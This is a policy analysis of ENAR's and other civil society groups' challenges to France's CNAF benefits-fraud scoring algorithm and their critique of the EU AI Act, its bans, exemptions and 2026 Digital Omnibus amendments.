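La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and 14 other organisations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024. According to a brief published by ANAS, the French association of social workers and one of the claimants, they are asking the court to annul an implicit decision (in French law, usually a request left unanswered) by CNAF's director. The claimants rely on data protection law and the ban on discrimination. They object to both the scale of the surveillance and the choice of targets, and argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) also names disabled people among those the system treats with suspicion from the outset.

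In ANAS's *15 organisations de la société civile attaquent l'algorithme de notation* (2024), the claimants call their action the first against a public service body's targeting algorithm. That can be true only within France, because a Dutch court had already ruled on SyRI in 2020.

The claimants have gained useful evidence since then. La Quadrature du Net reports that the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsperson, confirmed the discrimination in an opinion to the court in October 2025, and that an internal CNAF study from the same year recognised discriminatory effects. On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the source code of its current model, having earlier refused to release the code in use. In that day's press kit, CNAF points to its emphasis on trust and to its ethics committee, which includes user associations and outside experts. CNAF (2025), the notes of a working group of that committee,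 is more candid. It mentions a high risk of litigation over targeting models across Europe and says that CNAF will find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

ENAR joined the case against the CNAF's algorithm late and in a supporting role. It was one of ten organisations that joined on 20 January 2026, along with EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon and several French trade unions. La Quadrature du Net calls them "new plaintiffs", but the brief linked in its announcement is a *mémoire en intervention*. In French administrative procedure, an intervener supports one side's case and cannot add its own claims. ENAR's *Strategic litigation against the CNAF's algorithm* (2026) attributes the findings of discrimination to La Quadrature du Net rather than to ENAR's own research.

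La Quadrature du Net wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply in every member state. The group expected written arguments to close at the end of January 2026 and a hearing to follow in the spring. But the claimants' lawyer was still filing written arguments in February (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2026, *Mémoire en observations*). It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has ruled since.

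How much the AI Act could add depends first on whether it covers CNAF's scoring algorithm. CNAF describes algorithms as something it uses now and AI as something to use "à terme", in the longer run, so it may deny that the tool is AI. Under the Act, a system that learns its coefficients from data can count as AI, but one that only applies rules written by staff does not. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce and reclaim them. CNAF could argue that its tool does neither, since it only selects people for checks.

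If the Act does cover the tool, CNAF would have to write a FRIA that names the groups at risk. Single parents could cite it in court, or at least cite the summary in the database. The database would also include a short description of the tool's data and logic, though this would reveal much less than the source code CNAF has already released. Article 85 would let ENAR or any parent complain that CNAF had skipped the assessment or broken another rule of the Act, but discrimination itself would still fall under equality law.

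Article 86 might not help a parent who loses money after an inspection. CNAF could reply that it based the decision on what the inspector found and used the score only to choose whom to inspect. The parent would then have to argue that selecting someone for inspection is itself a decision with significant effects. Article 110 would probably not help either, because a family claiming a statutory benefit is not a consumer dealing with a trader.

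None of this could have helped the claimants in 2024. The European Union's 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design.

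## What was ENAR's verdict on the final law, and what has it done since 2024?

ENAR gave its verdict on the AI Act in *A dangerous precedent*, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's joint statement on Parliament's final vote in March 2024. The coalition's members wrote the statement collectively, and the list at the end names three academics and 15 organisations, including ENAR. ENAR also published the statement on its own website. ENAR was therefore a co-author this time and not just a signatory, though the statement does not show which parts it contributed.

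### The charge of a separate regime

The coalition mainly objects that the Act creates "a parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities, with weaker rules than everyone else must follow. It blames pressure from governments and from police and security industry lobbies, and expects migrants and racialised people to suffer first because the authorities already watch them most. It concedes that the Act "takes positive steps in other areas", but doesn't name any. In its analysis three weeks later, the wider coalition named two: impact assessments and the registration of systems by public authorities.

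The charge is largely fair. Police and migration authorities register their systems in the closed part of the EU database. The Act also requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. But the coalition overstates the exemption when it writes that these authorities are exempt from "the most important rules and safeguards". A police force with a high-risk system must still carry out an impact assessment and have trained staff oversee the system, and the developer must meet the same data and testing standards as the maker of a recruitment tool.

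The governments had a legal argument for the national security exemption, since the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The usual argument for a closed register is that a public one would let suspects know which tools the police have. Slides on the original draft in the Council of the EU's files describe its bans as deliberately narrow, to keep them proportionate and avoid hindering innovation. MEPs who defended the compromise could point out that the draft had four bans and the final Act has eight.

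### Facial recognition and race

In July 2023 ENAR, Access Now and the other signatories demanded a ban, without exceptions, on anyone using remote biometric identification in public places, whether live or on recordings. Parliament had backed a full ban on live use that June, but its negotiators gave it up in the December deal, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

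The final rule is in Article 5, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form. It bans only live identification, only by or for the police, and only in publicly accessible spaces. The police may still use it for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
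- to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life or safety
- to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

These exceptions have stricter conditions than the coalition's phrase "(limited) prohibitions" suggests. They apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them. The police must first complete an impact assessment, and may look only for specific people. They need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they may begin without it, but must request it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data.

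In other respects the rule is looser than it appears. A recital excludes border control from the definition of a publicly accessible space, so the ban does not cover border checkpoints. The Act classes identification from recordings as high-risk but does not ban it. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) gives CCTV footage as an example. Police who may not scan a crowd live could search the footage for a suspect the next day, and could ask for authorisation up to 48 hours after starting.

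Only one ban mentions race, and the March statement does not discuss it. The coalition had asked for a ban on all systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics. Article 5 bans only those that categorise individuals to infer their race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list leaves out disability and nationality. It also omits ethnic origin, which EU data protection law names alongside race, so Roma people may have to argue that "race" includes them.

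This ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, those words would let the police infer race from faces. A recital suggests a narrower meaning, since its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour.

### Predictive policing and lie detectors

The coalition wanted to ban all predictive policing, whether it targets individuals, groups or places. Article 5 bans only systems that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime, and only if the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that help an officer assess a person's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts linked to it.

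A tool that predicts that a teenager will commit burglary because of his age, his address and his brother's record should therefore be illegal. If the tool also gives weight to his own past offences, it is probably lawful but high-risk. The law here conflicts with the argument of ENAR's 2019 study, because a recorded offence can be a verifiable fact and still reflect biased policing.

The ban does not cover forecasts about places. Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System, for example, does not make predictions about particular people, and Annex III does not clearly cover it either. ENAR's account of how patrols and records reinforce each other fits this kind of system best, so the coalition lost more on this point than the word "ban" suggests.

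The March statement is accurate on emotion recognition. The coalition had demanded a general ban, but the Act bans these systems only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act classifies lie detectors for police and migration work as high-risk but does not ban them, so a border agency may use one on an asylum seeker even though it may not use AI to read its own guards' emotions.

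### Migration

The coalition did not obtain its two main demands on migration, which were bans on AI that profiles individual migrants as risks and on forecasts used to stop people from arriving. The statement refers to forecasts that help authorities carry out pushbacks, in which they force people back across a border without considering their claims.

But the coalition's claim that the bans "do not extend to the migration context" is too broad. The bans prohibit an asylum office from inferring an applicant's religion from her face, using social scoring, or building a facial recognition database by scraping photos from the internet. And some member states treat irregular entry as a crime, so a lawyer could argue that the ban on predicting crime covers some profiling of migrants.

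The statement also wrongly says that the high-risk list excludes biometric identification systems. The list, in Annex III, includes remote biometric identification in general, as well as AI used to detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum and border control. It also covers assessments of the risk that a traveller will migrate irregularly, and tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. It does exclude systems that only check a travel document or confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so it probably leaves out some fingerprint scanners. The statement is right that forecasts of migration movements are not on the list.

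The coalition writes that AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply with the Act until 2030. It names Eurodac (asylum seekers' fingerprints), the Schengen Information System (police and border alerts) and ETIAS (travel authorisation for visa-free visitors). Under *Article 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, components in use before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The Act's bans apply to them regardless, and later components get no extension.

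The rules are even more lenient for private companies, whose older high-risk systems never have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The Act's *Recital 177* presents the 2030 deadlines for public authorities and EU databases as an exception to that rule, made for public accountability. People in these databases must still wait more than six years from the Act's entry into force, and most of them cannot vote in the EU.

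### National security and exports

The coalition had asked the negotiators to reject the Council's exemption for national security, but they kept it. The March statement warns that governments can now exempt any activity they deem relevant to national security. The Act's exemption is narrower than that, since it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service shares a facial recognition tool with detectives investigating theft, the tool comes under the Act. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in cases on phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

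But the Act does not define national security or require authorities to disclose when they rely on the exemption, which also covers private contractors. An outsider would have to discover a system before challenging it, so the coalition's warning may describe what happens in practice better than the Act's wording does.

The coalition wanted EU developers to follow the same rules when their systems affect people outside the EU, but the Act does not require this. A company may develop a system that infers people's religion from their faces and sell it abroad, provided nobody uses its output in the EU.

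### The bans in practice

The coalition wrote that the Act would take two to five years to enter into force, but it did so in August 2024. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, although the high-risk rules take much longer to apply. The Commission issued its guidelines on the bans two days after the bans took effect. These guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*.

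Civil society groups had tried to influence the guidelines during a consultation that closed on 11 December 2024. In a joint statement in Statewatch's *Human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines*, groups asked the Commission to interpret the bans broadly and to view AI systems in the context of discrimination and racism. ENAR also contributed to the consultation, but its annual report does not describe its arguments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) keep to the narrow reading for place-based crime forecasts, treating them as generally outside the ban.

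A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In some countries, several authorities each enforce different bans. The lack of announced action may mean that police forces and companies have dropped the banned systems, or that nobody is looking for them.

### ENAR's work since the vote

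Most of ENAR's own work on AI since the vote has been for its members and other activists. In May 2024 it held a two-day workshop on digital policing with the group Weaving Liberation. That year it also published reports on its three roundtables, which covered racial discrimination by algorithms in migration, law enforcement and welfare. The original plan was a single final report, to be presented in Brussels. ENAR's working group on AI and digital rights met five times in 2024, once in person. ENAR later advertised for a consultant to develop a digital rights toolkit for activists.

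ENAR also contributed to a project of the Commission and the Council of Europe (the human rights organisation in Strasbourg) that helps equality bodies find algorithmic discrimination in public administration. This could be useful because those bodies can request documents about police systems that ENAR cannot see. Joint statements remained a smaller part of the work. ENAR co-signed more than 30 in 2024, but only five were on digital policy, along with two manifestos.

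AI is a minor theme in ENAR's wider lobbying. Before the EU's anti-racism strategy for 2026–2030 came out, ENAR sent the Commission a policy brief, *The New Anti-Racism Strategy*, which covered digital rights alongside migration, policing, climate and the economy. The Commission published the strategy on 20 January 2026, the day ENAR joined the French case against CNAF's benefits algorithm. ENAR's response the next day, *The new EU Anti-Racism Strategy* (2026), does not mention AI.

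ENAR mainly objects to the strategy's definition of structural racism as racism that accumulates over a person's lifetime. In ENAR's view, this reduces a system built into laws and institutions to a series of individual acts. It also criticises the strategy for not addressing the EU's part in militarising borders, and calls policing, migration governance and security "central sites of structural racism", the same three fields as in the March 2024 statement. ENAR seems to regard AI as one more tool of policies it already opposed. Amnesty International made the link explicit in its own submission on the strategy, naming the AI Act among the laws that enable racism and need review.

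### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Six days earlier, ENAR and 126 other organisations had urged it not to. ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025) calls the plan the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history and warns that companies could secretly exempt risky systems from oversight. ENAR added its own argument that biased AI, poor moderation and a limited understanding of racism already help hate speech spread online, and that weaker safeguards would make this worse. ENAR did not mention the police or borders.

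ENAR and 39 others also signed Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, an undated letter from just before the trilogues, probably in spring 2026. The signatories wanted the institutions to reject the amendments outright. They objected that the Commission had neither assessed the impact of its proposal nor consulted the public properly.

They lost the main argument. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and the largest change was to the timetable.

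| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the 2024 Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems on the Annex III list, including policing and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Older Annex III systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| AI in the EU's migration databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

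The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. Without it, developers would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. But the delay also increases the number of systems that count as old. A tool that a police force first uses in 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the original timetable, and now it has until August 2030. The same applies to later copies of a model already on the market before December 2027, as long as its design does not change.

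The signatories did better on registration. The Commission had wanted to end the duty to register systems that their developers declare not to be high-risk, which was close to the secret exemption feared in the November letter. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but shortened the entries. The signatories lost on access to documents. Equality bodies and similar authorities must now request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority rather than directly from the company or police force, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

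One amendment could help ENAR, which has long campaigned for equality data broken down by race, although the 2026 letter does not mention it. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this to organisations that use AI and to developers of other systems, under strict conditions. A benefits office could therefore check whether its algorithm flags black claimants more often, but the amendment does not require such checks.

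### Why defend a law that failed?

Within two years, ENAR went from calling the AI Act a dangerous precedent to defending it as one of the EU's "hard-won protections". The two positions are compatible because the 2024 verdict was mainly about policing, migration and security. The Act also covers recruitment, education and welfare, where racialised people face discrimination too. ENAR's stated reason for defending the Act in 2025 was that weaker safeguards would deepen existing inequalities.

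There are other good reasons to oppose the amendments, though ENAR has not spelled them out. The Act limits what national parliaments can add, so they might not be able to replace a safeguard that the EU removes. The amendments also kept the exemptions for police and border authorities while delaying the duties those authorities do have. ENAR could therefore oppose the amendments without defending the parts of the law it had condemned.

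Reopening the Act could in theory have given ENAR another chance to win the bans it had wanted. In 2026, lawmakers added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, but they added none on AI for policing or migration.
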